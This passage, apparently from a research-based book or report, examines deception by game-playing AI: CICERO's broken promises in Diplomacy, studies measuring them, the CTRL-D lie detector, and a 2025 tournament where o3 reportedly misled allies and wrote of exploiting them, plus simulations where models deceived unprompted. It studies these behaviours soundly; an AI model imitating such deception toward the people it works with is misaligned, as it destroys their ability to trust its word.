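Everyone who plays Diplomacy accepts that others may lie to them, which is a good reason not to condemn CICERO for breaking a promise. But Rovatsos attached the condition that people should know when they are playing against an AI and that it can bluff. CICERO's opponents did not know that one of the players was a program.

The objection also doesn't answer the main complaint. Park and colleagues were testing Meta's claims about CICERO, which the company had advertised as honest. Meta's *AI Gameplay*, a promotional page, has a section headed "Using honesty as a tactic". Some journalists went further than the researchers had. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* said that "Cicero does not lie" and that its designers had made it "totally honest". Even if players have no right to complain about a lie that the rules permit,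 readers can complain if the developers described their system wrongly.

Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, directed the criticism at the company, asking who was more deceptive, a system trained to excel at Diplomacy or the company that "tried to persuade us that such system wouldn't lie to win". Chávez Heras also faulted the paper's definition for leaving out the people who give a system its goals.

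The transcripts count against some of these claims more than others, depending on how each claim is worded. A single false statement, such as the girlfriend remark, is enough to refute "totally honest". Refuting the claim that CICERO never backstabs intentionally requires evidence that it was planning an attack when it promised not to make one. The North Sea case might provide that evidence, but only if CICERO's intents at the time are also examined. The *Science* article's phrase "largely honest" is a claim about how often CICERO is honest, so a handful of examples can't refute it.

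Park and Goldstein gave a different answer to the objection about games in The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*. They called it short-sighted to treat game-playing systems as harmless, because capabilities developed for games could contribute to deceptive products. CICERO is a doubtful example of that danger, since its planning system does little besides work out Diplomacy orders.

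The paper's claim that CICERO learned to deceive is also doubtful, because CICERO exchanged no messages in the games it played against itself during training. A likelier explanation for its broken promises is that Meta combined a language model that makes commitments with a planner that can abandon them. That supports a more modest version of the paper's warning, which is that designers can try to make a system honest, believe they have largely succeeded, and still leave its allies unable to rely on its word.

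### Four cases from forty games

Park and colleagues looked for deception and published examples, which is a reasonable way to show that it happens but not how often. They do not report how many promises CICERO made, how many it kept, or how its human opponents compared. Both of their transcript examples come from a game that CICERO won by a wide margin, and nothing indicates that this game was typical.

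If the error rate from Meta's filter tests held in the league, nearly 50 of the 5,277 messages that CICERO sent there contradicted its plan. Anyone searching the transcripts would have a good chance of finding several messages that looked like lies, even if CICERO worked exactly as its designers described. Sincere promises that CICERO later dropped could also look like lies.

The same figures offer little reassurance to CICERO's allies. Even with only one contradictory message per game, a player can lose a supply center if that message comes at the wrong time, and the estimate leaves out every promise that CICERO meant and then abandoned. Judging whether CICERO was "largely honest" required counting its promises and comparing them with its orders, as Wongkamjan and colleagues later did in new games against people.

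## CICERO measured against human players

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games in which people played against CICERO, to compare its promises with people's. The researchers recorded what players planned before talking, what they said, and what they finally ordered.

### Games with a known bot

Two to four people played in each game, and copies of CICERO filled the remaining seats. Over the 24 games, people held 69 seats and CICERO held 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. A typical game had 14 movement turns, each with ten minutes for negotiation.

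Meta had hidden CICERO's presence, but Wongkamjan and colleagues told the players they would face a bot and asked them to guess which powers it controlled. The guesses had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. Even people who had never played against CICERO reached 0.77. Most players therefore had a good idea of when they were talking to a program, which could have affected how far they trusted it.

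The human players entered their plans before each round of negotiation, and the researchers logged CICERO's intents. The human players also marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. CICERO sent 20,270 of the 27,665 messages in the games, an average of about 205 per CICERO seat, compared with about 107 per human seat.

### From a sentence to an order

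To compare messages with orders, the researchers had to extract actions from ordinary English. They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph of who does what to whom. If England suggests that Germany move its fleet into Sweden from the Skagerrak, a neighboring sea, and Germany agrees, the parser should record that Germany has committed to that move.

Players often leave out details that the parser needs. Annotators labeled 8,878 utterances from Peskov's games to train it. About half (4,412) contained no action, and only 598 described one completely. The rest left out details such as which unit would move or what the speaker was agreeing to. Training on the labeled utterances raised the parser's score for matching the annotators' graphs from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100, so the parser still made many mistakes.

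The researchers tested for broken commitments with the formula given earlier, which returns 1 when a player's final orders omit a promised action. For example, it returns 1 if Germany agrees to enter Sweden but instead attacks England in Norway.

Measuring persuasion also requires the plan from before the conversation. Let *P* be the orders that a player planned before talking, *a* an action that someone else suggests to that player, and *A* the player's final orders. Then

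Per(*P*, *a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∈ *A* and *a* ∉ *P*, and 0 otherwise.

If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England suggests it, the formula counts this as England persuading Germany. If Germany already planned to move to Sweden, the result is 0. The formula cannot show that England's message caused the change, since Germany might have changed its plan because of something Russia wrote.

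### How much talking helped CICERO

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of CICERO held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. CICERO was clearly the stronger player, winning from about 20% of its seats, while people won from at most 6% of theirs. The size of its advantage depended on which power it played. As Austria, CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers and people with 1.0, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

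Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether CICERO's messages contributed to its strength by having it play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could communicate and four could not. In 60 games, the three copies exchanged ordinary messages. In another 60, only messages about game actions went through. In the last 60, random messages from old Diplomacy games replaced theirs.

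The best condition, in which only messages about actions went through, added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of language ran from −0.5 to 0.9 centers, so the experiment found no clear benefit but could have missed a gain of almost one center. The experiment also tested only how copies of CICERO respond to one another. People might respond differently, and the researchers proposed further games between a less talkative CICERO and human opponents.

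The games with people do suggest that CICERO was a weak negotiator. CICERO and the human players each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but with different success:

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
| CICERO to human | 10.9% |
| Human to CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% |

The persuasion detector was fairly accurate, with a precision of 0.81 (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and a recall of 0.72 (the share of real cases that it flags). However, CICERO's low success rate with people may be partly due to their knowing it was a bot. They might have ignored a good suggestion that they would have accepted from a person.

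CICERO was also hard to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that it "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". Players may also have failed to persuade it because its own plan was usually better than the one they offered.

### Fewer broken promises but more suspicion

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that CICERO broke commitments to people about half as often, per message, as people broke commitments to one another. Yet people suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected one another.

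| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Marked as lies by the sender | Suspected by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | Not applicable | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | Not applicable |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | Not applicable | Not applicable |

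The percentages for marked lies differ from the published ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of human messages were lies to CICERO and 0.6% were lies to other people, but they divide both counts by all 7,395 human messages. People sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to one another, so these figures exaggerate the difference. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%. People still lied to CICERO more often, which the researchers attribute to a belief that it doesn't hold grudges, but the ratio is 2.7 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. (The counts for the two kinds of recipient add up to 32 more than the stated total, which is too few to affect the result.)

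The recipients' suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Of the 162 human messages that recipients suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies. Senders marked 45 lies in all, so suspecting the same share of messages (7.1%) at random would have caught about three. People's suspicions of CICERO may have been just as inaccurate, but this can't be checked in the same way because CICERO did not mark its own lies.

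People nevertheless distrusted CICERO. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, but only 17% said the same of the AI players. CICERO sometimes contradicted itself, and a recipient could easily mistake a confused message for a dishonest one. People may also have distrusted it simply because they recognized it as a bot, or it may have betrayed them in ways that the commitment detector could not identify.

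### What the detector missed

The researchers checked the detector on 4,792 messages that experts had reviewed. The experts found 28 broken commitments, and the detector flagged 20 of them, a recall of 0.71. It also flagged 19 messages that the experts had not identified as broken commitments, so its precision was 0.51. About half of the flags in the table could therefore be false alarms.

In one false alarm, Italy had promised to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if an attack dislodged its army. The parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector flagged Italy for not doing so. Short replies such as "Sure" caused similar errors because the parser sometimes produced a made-up move for them.

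These errors do not necessarily undermine the comparison between CICERO and people. The 19 false alarms amount to 0.4% of the messages without a broken commitment. If the detector had the same error rates for every sender, the corrected figures would be about 0.5% for CICERO's messages to people and 1.6% for people's messages to one another, a wider gap than before the correction. But the researchers do not report the detector's accuracy separately for CICERO and for people. If flags on human messages were correct only half as often as flags on CICERO's, the gap would disappear.

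A bigger problem is that these rates divide by all messages, including the many that contain no promise. If one message in 20 contained a promise that the detector could check, a rate of 0.76% per message would mean CICERO broke 15% of those promises. And if CICERO made such promises half as often per message as people did, the two would have broken about the same share.

In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model and CICERO's models to find agreements about particular units in online games between people. Players kept 8,344 of the 11,008 agreements detected and broke the other 24%. Counting agreements therefore gives a far higher rate than the 1.5% of messages in the other study, though this figure is also rough, since only 63% of the agreements the method detected in a test were real.

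Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector compares only individual moves with orders, and it looks back no further than the previous message. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived CICERO by answering "Of course!" to its offer of an alliance. The detector could not flag this because Italy had not promised any particular move. In another game, France and Germany discussed at length how to coordinate and keep their units away from their shared border. Germany then moved into Ruhr, and the detector missed this too.

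A detector of broken commitments misses many of the messages that players themselves mark as lies. People marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, but the detector found only 63 broken commitments among all the messages they sent it. The players and the detector also flagged mostly different messages. In a sample of 1,611 messages from four games, senders had marked 75 as lies, and experts agreed with only three of those marks. The experts also found 13 deceptive messages that the senders had not marked.

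### The charges against CICERO after these games

The new games confirm that CICERO broke promises to people. Corrected for the detector's errors, the count is roughly 35 cases, or about 1.5 per game, with an average of four copies of CICERO in each game. The count excludes broken alliances and long deceptions.

The results fit poorly with Park and colleagues' description of CICERO as "an expert liar". An expert liar would be more convincing than other players, but people doubted CICERO more and followed fewer of its suggestions. Its promises about moves also appear to have been at least as reliable as people's, unless it made far fewer of them. But Wongkamjan and colleagues go too far in concluding that humans are more deceptive than CICERO in general. Their measure is weakest for lasting agreements, such as the demilitarized zone and the non-aggression agreement in the earlier dispute,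 and CICERO's design makes its promises about later turns especially unreliable.

These games also don't show whether CICERO planned any of its breaches. The researchers used the plans they had logged to measure persuasion, not to check whether each promise matched the plan behind it. That check would have been the most direct test so far of the claim that CICERO meant its promises when it made them.

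### Calculating who gains from misplaced trust

*Should I Trust You?*, a 2025 study by many of the same researchers, presents CTRL-D, a program that tries to warn a player about a deceptive proposal before the orders are public, while the warning can still help. It uses CICERO's value function to find proposals that look attractive but would hurt the player if the sender broke its word.

The program first extracts two things from a message: the orders *r* that the sender requests from the recipient, and the orders *p* that the sender promises to give. It then uses CICERO's policy to choose orders *o* that the recipient might otherwise give, and considers orders *b* with which the sender might betray the recipient. If *u*ᵣ and *u*ₛ are the estimated future rewards of the recipient and the sender, three differences describe the proposal:

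Bait = *u*ᵣ(*r*, *p*) − *u*ᵣ(*o*, *p*)

Switch = *u*ᵣ(*r*, *p*) − *u*ᵣ(*r*, *b*)

Edge = *u*ₛ(*r*, *b*) − *u*ₛ(*o*, *b*)

The bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting if the sender were honest. The switch is what the recipient would lose if it accepted and the sender then betrayed it. The edge is how much the recipient's cooperation would help a sender who was planning a betrayal.

In the study's example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia against Turkey. Italy has a unit in Trieste that could either give this support or attack Vienna.

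| Measure | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy supports Serbia rather than attacking Vienna, and Austria keeps its word | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy supports Serbia, and Austria keeps its word rather than attacking Trieste | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria attacks Trieste, and Italy supports Serbia rather than attacking Vienna | 0.011 |

Helping Austria looks worthwhile to Italy, but Italy could lose almost twice as much as it could gain. If Austria attacks Trieste, Italy ends up 0.048 worse off than if it had attacked Vienna while Austria's army held in Serbia.

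The three values measure temptation, but an honest ally may make a proposal with the same values and then keep its word. CTRL-D therefore combines them with a numerical representation of the message's text from the language model BERT, and a small neural network estimates the probability that the message is a lie. The researchers trained this network on 1,844 messages from Peskov's games and tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which their senders had marked as lies.

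### High precision, low recall

CTRL-D flagged 20 of the 1,000 test messages, and 19 of those 20 were lies, a precision of 95%. However, it caught only 24% of the lies. Because it flagged so few messages, its true precision could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%.

In the method's single false alarm, Germany had promised not to interfere with a Russian move if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

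CTRL-D failed to flag 61 lies. Of these, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could represent, so the value function had nothing to evaluate. The parser misread the other 20, and correcting the misreadings by hand raised recall only to 30%. When the researchers limited the test to messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall rose to 41% and precision fell to 87%.

The researchers compared CTRL-D with Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model. They gave Llama the board, the messages and the orders that CICERO would give in the sender's position. In one version, Llama judged directly whether the sender was being deceptive. In another, it compared the proposed orders with CICERO's, and the method flagged the message if at least half did not match.

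| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Human recipients in Peskov's games | 25.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparison with predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama, given bait, switch and edge | 8.1% | 57.5% |

Llama's direct judgments were almost useless. It flagged 45.5% of the messages as lies, including 412 true ones, and its precision was 9.5%. Flagging messages at random would have given a precision of 8%, the share of test messages that were lies. One reason is that Llama treated CICERO's predicted orders as the sender's actual plan, although a position usually allows many reasonable moves. Asking it to reason step by step did not improve its precision. These results come from a small 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

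### What the value function contributes

It is unclear how much CICERO's value function contributes to CTRL-D's success, because the study didn't test a version of the same network that uses only the text. In preliminary tests using the values alone, flagging every proposal whose three values exceeded fixed thresholds gave a precision of only 14%, and a weighted sum of the values gave 25%, so the text must matter a great deal.

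The results of Kulkarni and colleagues support the same conclusion. The researchers compared each real agreement with alternative orders for the same units and ranked them by how likely the players were to follow them. A score of 1 means that the real agreement always ranked first. With CICERO's value estimates alone, agreements that players kept scored 0.36 and those they broke scored 0.37, so the estimates did not distinguish between the two. The scores were 0.74 for kept agreements and 0.26 for broken ones when the researchers combined an agreement's value with a prediction, based partly on the players' conversation, of whether the partner would honor it.

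A detector can also work without a value function. In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a very small classifier on Peskov's messages, using the text, features such as hedging words and pronouns, and basic facts about the game. They treated messages not marked as lies as unlabeled, instead of assuming that all were true, because lies are rare. The classifier's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for lies and for truthful messages, was 0.60. CTRL-D's results work out to about 0.67 on the same measure, while calling every message truthful would score about 0.49. The two studies used different test messages, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.67 is only suggestive.

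*Should I Trust You?* also tests both methods on a much larger collection of online games. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages there, and human reviewers who compared the flagged messages with the senders' orders judged 73% of the flags correct. Llama's comparison with predicted orders flagged 6.6% of messages, and 28% of those flags were correct. Because the reviewers relied on orders, this test measured broken commitments better than it measured lies.

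The researchers have not yet tried CTRL-D in live games. They intend its warnings to make players stop and reconsider suspicious proposals. But a player would be wrong to take the absence of a warning as a sign of honesty, because CTRL-D misses about three lies in four. A dishonest player could also use the same calculations to choose an offer with an attractive bait and a large edge. The researchers acknowledge that work on detecting deception may similarly help future systems hide it.

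## The 2025 tournament among language models

Meta trained CICERO on human Diplomacy games and built its planner only for that game. By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full-press game without special training. They needed only a program, called a harness, that described the board in words, passed on their messages and collected their orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by the organizers of the tournament described below, presents a harness that works even with models small enough to run on a local computer.

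CICERO's designers tried to keep it honest by basing its messages on its planned moves and filtering out contradictions. In the 2025 games, one language model writes both an agent's messages and its orders, and nothing forces them to match.

### Richelieu, a step between

After CICERO and before these games, Guan, Kong and colleagues built an agent called Richelieu on general language models such as GPT-4, without using records of human games (*Richelieu*, 2024). It plays against copies of itself, stores what happened, and later looks up similar situations. To decide whether to trust a statement, it first infers the speaker's current aim from the board and checks whether the statement fits that aim. It also considers similar past cases and an honesty score for the speaker, which it updates by comparing what players said with what they did.

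Richelieu's instructions allow it to "actively deceive others to achieve his own goals", and before it writes a message it considers whether it needs to deceive the recipient. In one game where it played Germany, England proposed a ceasefire and a joint attack on France. Richelieu suspected a trick. It pretended to accept, told France that it wanted peace, and kept its army in Belgium. England then attacked Belgium, but the attack failed.

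When Richelieu had four seats and CICERO three, Richelieu won from 6.8% of its seats and CICERO from 6.0%. When Richelieu had three and CICERO four, the figures were 6.7% and 6.1%. If each line-up played 1,000 games, the study's usual number, gaps this small could be due to chance. Without Richelieu's extra steps for planning, negotiation and memory, the underlying language model won from 0.4% of its seats.

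### Eighteen models, seven to a game

Alex Duffy, head of AI training at Every's consulting business, launched AI Diplomacy on June 5, 2025. Every, a media company that also sells software, lists 18 models, including four from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic. Seven play in each game, one for each power. In each negotiation phase, a model may send up to five messages, either privately to one rival or publicly to all. Every streamed the games on Twitch.

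Published accounts disagree about how many games were played. Every's newsletter (2025) wrote of "dozens of games" lasting up to 36 hours each, while Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report on Duffy's article, counts 15. Fifteen games have 105 seats, or fewer than six per model, so the average model could not have played each of the seven powers even once. With 45 games, it could have played each power two or three times, which is still very few if the choice of power matters as much as it did for CICERO.

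### How o3 won

OpenAI's o3 was the clear winner, according to Firstpost, which mistakenly calls the model "ChatGPT 3.0". Most published stories about o3 in the tournament involve Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was often its victim.

In one game, o3 played Italy and Gemini played Germany. According to Every, o3 told Germany they were allies while secretly arranging its downfall, and told different players different stories for more than 40 game years. In another sequence, Gemini looked likely to win, and o3 led a coalition to stop it. But o3 secretly protected Germany from elimination, then changed course and took the victory itself. A weakened Germany presumably kept the other coalition members busy.

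The models also kept private diaries. Firstpost reports that o3 once wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini, and was prepared to "exploit German collapse".

### Open threats and a promised draw

DeepSeek's R1 was much more direct. It opened one game with the message "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Duffy was struck that nobody had prompted this aggression. R1's personality also varied with the country it played, and it came close to winning more than once.

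R1's threat may have been more honest than many of the friendly messages in these games. It was a lie only if R1 did not mean it, and it warned the other player, which a player planning a betrayal tries not to do.

Gemini 2.5 Pro won one game. According to Firstpost, it built alliances and then outmaneuvered its opponents with rapid attacks. Duffy found Meta's Llama 4 Maverick surprisingly good at gaining allies and planning betrayals. Alibaba's QwQ-32b, playing England, wrote 300-word diplomatic messages and was eliminated early.

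Every wrote that the Claude models preferred peace "even when it meant certain defeat", and said in its Product Hunt launch post that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone". Firstpost describes a game in which a Claude model began as Gemini's ally but changed sides after o3 persuaded it that a four-way draw was possible. Then o3 betrayed and eliminated Claude, and went on to win. Every's published rules mention only an outright win, so o3 may have offered Claude a result that the game did not allow.

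If the model was Opus 4, this story is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude refused to betray anyone, because Claude left its ally Gemini to join another player's plan. If Gemini was still relying on the alliance when Claude acted against it, then Claude betrayed an ally too. Claude may have told Gemini first, or it may have believed that a draw would be good for everyone. Either would make it more honest than o3 but not perfectly loyal.

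### What a private diary can prove

The dispute over CICERO's promise to England was hard to settle because the transcripts showed its messages but not its plans. A diary can record those plans. If a model writes in its diary that it will attack Germany, then promises Germany peace, and then attacks, the promise was a premeditated lie.

To show that a particular promise was a lie, however, we need evidence that the plan to break it came before the promise. The part of o3's entry about exploiting a collapse concerns the future, and is good evidence that o3 was planning to take advantage of Germany. The part about having misled Germany is a description of past events, which a model could write after an ordinary change of plan, or even a mistake, because it makes a better story.

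*When Agents Lie* (2026) studies language models in six games simpler than Diplomacy. Each model states a private plan, makes an announcement and then acts, so the researchers can check whether a broken promise was planned in advance. In the study, how often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game, which is a reason not to infer a model's general character from Diplomacy alone.

Unlike CICERO's intents, a diary entry is just more text by the same model, and the model's later messages and orders may not follow it. Even an entry written at the right time is not a direct record of how the model chose its orders. A stated plan is more convincing if the model's orders carry it out, especially if this happens many times.

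The published episodes cannot show how often the models betrayed each other. The company Every picked them from many long games for an article that promoted a launch and advertised its own software, and dramatic betrayals make better stories than lasting alliances. Words such as "manipulator" and "pacifist" also encourage readers to see a personality in what may be a few unusual games. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* calls the experiment a "technological Rorschach test" that revealed people's projections as well as the models' biases.

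### Whether deceit won the games

According to the subtitle of Duffy's launch article, the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray", but deception may not fully explain o3's success, because o3 was also good at the rest of the game. In August 2025, Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reported that o3 made barely more errors in its orders as it gained units, while the error rates of smaller models rose sharply. In addition, o3 led a set of 20 games in which various models played France against weaker opponents.

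As with CICERO, o3's wins may be due more to its moves than to its messages. Researchers could test this by having o3 play the same positions with and without permission to lie. If it won about as often when it had to be truthful, its strength did not come from lying.

The results also depend on the prompts, which the organizers rewrote several times. Every found that telling GPT-5 to play more aggressively turned it "from a patsy into a formidable contender". A ranking of models therefore partly measures how well each one responded to a particular prompt.

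### Why Claude kept the peace

Claude Opus 4's conduct has at least three possible explanations. It may have valued keeping its word, or peace, more than winning. It may have misunderstood the goal, for instance by thinking a shared draw was a good result. Or it may have been a weak player that did not see when an attack would succeed. Only the first explanation would be a reason to trust it when it understood what it could gain by cheating.

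All three explanations fit Claude's staying peaceful while losing. Its apparent acceptance of the four-way draw favors the second, though such an offer might also tempt a player who wanted peace for its own sake.

Ratings that Every later published show how the models saw their relationships with the other powers during each game. As most models gained supply centers, they rated these relationships much lower and came to see more rivals as enemies. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception, and its ratings became friendlier as it grew stronger. Weak play doesn't easily explain this, since it happened when Claude was doing well. But the ratings don't show how the models acted, and the other models may have judged the situation better. Players often unite against a leader, so a leader that sees more enemies may be right.

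Results from other Claude models do not settle the question either. Claude Sonnet 4 was a strong player even without special prompting, according to Every, so poor play was not common to all Claude models. Sonnet 4 was also not peaceful in every setting. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), it played the leader of a country in a simulated nuclear crisis against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three attempted deception without being told to. According to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne's account of the same research, Claude was the best of the three at building a reputation and then exploiting it, though only when the crisis had no deadline.

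A better test would start from a position where Claude has promised peace to a neighbor but could gain a lot by attacking. Every's organizers already had a suitable method, which they called "freeze-and-replay": they stopped a game at one decision and ran that decision again under different conditions. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change to the position | Claude values its promise | Claude misunderstands the goal | Claude misses the attack |
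|---|---|---|---|
| Explain that only an outright win counts | Little change | Attacks more often | Little change |
| Point out the attack and what it would gain | Little change | Little change | Attacks more often |
| Remove the promise from the conversation | Attacks more often | Little change | Little change |

The last comparison also separates honesty from a dislike of conflict. If Claude refused to attack even a neighbor to whom it had promised nothing, that would show it was peaceful but would be little evidence of whether its promises were reliable. A peaceful player can still lie, for example to stop two other powers from fighting.

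Claude may also have both misunderstood the goal and missed the attack. In that case, correcting either mistake alone might change nothing, so the test should also include a version that corrects both. Running the same positions with o3 would show whether the changes affect only Claude or language models in general.

### Later models and other games

Every announced a second contest, Battle of the Bots, for September 2025, in which people would write the prompts for competing agents. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists results from a Diplomacy environment for 15 models, several of them newer than those in Every's June 2025 launch. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%.

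These scores measure performance, not honesty. A later Claude Opus model does almost as well as o3, which could be because it has become more willing to betray its allies, better at winning without betraying them, or better at choosing orders.

The newest models have played other games of deception. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they can identify and execute its leader. Patel found that the models could carry out clever conspiracies together, but their long-term strategy was still limited. Because players assigned to the evil team have to deceive the others to win, the game is a good test of how well a model can lie, but not of whether it would keep a promise when it was free to choose.

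*Four Bridges* (2026) comes closer to answering that second question. In this game, some agents know about a deadly room and can warn the others, mislead them or steer them away without explaining why. Depending on the model, informed Claude agents behaved deceptively in 59% to 100% of runs, and informed GPT agents in 6% to 90%. The reputations that o3 and Claude Opus 4 gained in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how newer OpenAI and Anthropic models will behave.

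## How often language models keep their promises

The published episodes from the 2025 tournament show that language models betray each other, but not how often. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the organizers and several other researchers counted broken promises for four models. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of the promises that an AI judge found in their messages. A model can break a promise deliberately, or because it forgot the promise or could not write the order that would have kept it.

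### France against six copies of a small model

The researchers fixed as much of the game as possible so that they could compare scores across models. The tested model always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, played the other six powers. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders. Play stopped at the end of the game year 1925.

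After negotiating, a model writes a summary in its private diary and rates its relationship with every other power, from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). It then writes its orders. If it fails to answer within 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the program prompts it again. After repeated failures, the unit holds.

The score rewards survival, territory and early victory:

Score = *Y*ₐₗᵢᵥₑ + *SC* + *W*(*Y*ₘₐₓ − *Y*_win).

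*Y*ₐₗᵢᵥₑ is the year the model was eliminated, or the final year if it survived. *SC* is its number of supply centers at that point, and *W* is 1 if it won and 0 otherwise. The published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900, so France would score 41 if it survived to 1925 with 16 centers. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 40.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, and Mistral Small 31.1.

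### How the tracker finds broken promises

The researchers tracked promises in eight games each for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and Mistral Small. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted the promises into four types: neutrality (staying out of a conflict), defensive (non-aggression pacts and protection), offensive (joint attacks) and support (mostly help for another power's units). When there were several possible promises, the researchers kept the one that GPT-4o was most confident about.

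A second instance of GPT-4o compared each promise with France's next orders. It counted a promise as broken if France attacked despite a pact, supported someone else's attack, or failed to give promised help.

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defense | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
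| Offense | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| All types | 35.2% | about 44% | about 46% | 51.2% |

The totals for Qwen3 and Mistral Small are averages of the four rates, weighted by how often each model made each type of promise. Kimi K2's total is high partly because 48% of its promises were offensive, compared with 25% of Gemini's. But with Gemini's mix of promises, it would still have broken about 48% of them. Most of the gap comes from promises of neutrality and defense, which Kimi K2 broke nearly three times as often as Gemini did.

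The tracker uses a broad definition of a promise. The prompts in *Democratizing Diplomacy* tell the first judge to include suggestions that begin with "Let's" or "We should". If France suggests a joint attack on Munich but stays at home after England ignores the idea, the tracker can count a broken promise. The judge also includes conditional promises. If France offers to support England into Ruhr on the condition that England first leaves the Channel, and England stays there, France doesn't break its promise by withholding support. But the prompt tells the second judge to decide from the sender's actions, so it could easily miss that England had not met the condition. A promise made in spring about the fall can also look broken when the judge checks the spring orders.

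The tracker can also miss betrayals, because it checks only the next orders. In one game, Kimi K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies. In return, it offered to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany, discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps, and give Italy "peace with a secure Italian boot". Italy complied. About a year and a half later in game time, France ordered the army in Tuscany into Rome, an Italian supply center. A check of the next orders would probably have found the army moving to Tuscany as announced and counted the promise as kept.

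### Whether models break the promises that bind them most

All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises of neutrality and defense. The researchers interpret this as "an emergent understanding of strategic cost", with models making promises that are easy to keep, such as neutrality, and breaking the ones that would most limit their freedom.

Promises of support may not be the ones that limit a player most. Keeping a promise to support England into Ruhr takes one French unit for one turn. A non-aggression pact with England leaves France's units free to do many other things, but it may stop France from taking two or three English centers, which are often worth much more than one unit's turn. If models tended to break the promises that require them to give up the most, we might expect them to break non-aggression pacts most often.

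An agent that ignored its promises entirely would also break promises of support most often. Suppose the army in Burgundy has 20 legal orders and France picks one at random. France will keep a promise to stay out of Belgium 95% of the time, because only one order breaks it, and a promise to support England into Ruhr 5% of the time, because only one order fulfills it. This agent doesn't consider what it would give up strategically by keeping a promise, yet it produces the same ranking as the four models. The models kept 24% to 34% of their promises of support, so they probably did not ignore them altogether.

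The models also broke promises to their immediate neighbors more often than promises to distant powers. France can promise Turkey neutrality in 1901 and keep its word for years without trying, because it has no units near Turkey. The difference supports the idea that models make many promises that are easy to keep, but not that they choose those promises because they are easy.

A better test would compare promises of the same type. Researchers could estimate, perhaps with CICERO's value function, how much a model would gain by breaking each promise of support, as DeepMind's Learned Deviator does for contracts. If models break promises for strategic reasons, they should do so more often when they have more to gain. If the size of the gain makes no difference, forgetfulness or poor play is a more likely cause.

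### Promises that a model could not carry out

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders that models gave in the benchmark games. If orders for promised support failed at the same rate, rejections would explain only a small part of the 66% to 76% of promises of support that models broke. But support orders are harder than most. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports that models rarely use them and that the ones they do write are frequently invalid.

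The prompt makes supporting another power's units especially difficult. It lists the moves that France's units can make and the support they can give each other, but states that the model must work out support for other powers' units itself. So to keep its promise to England, France has to write an order that isn't on the list, while every order that would break the promise is.

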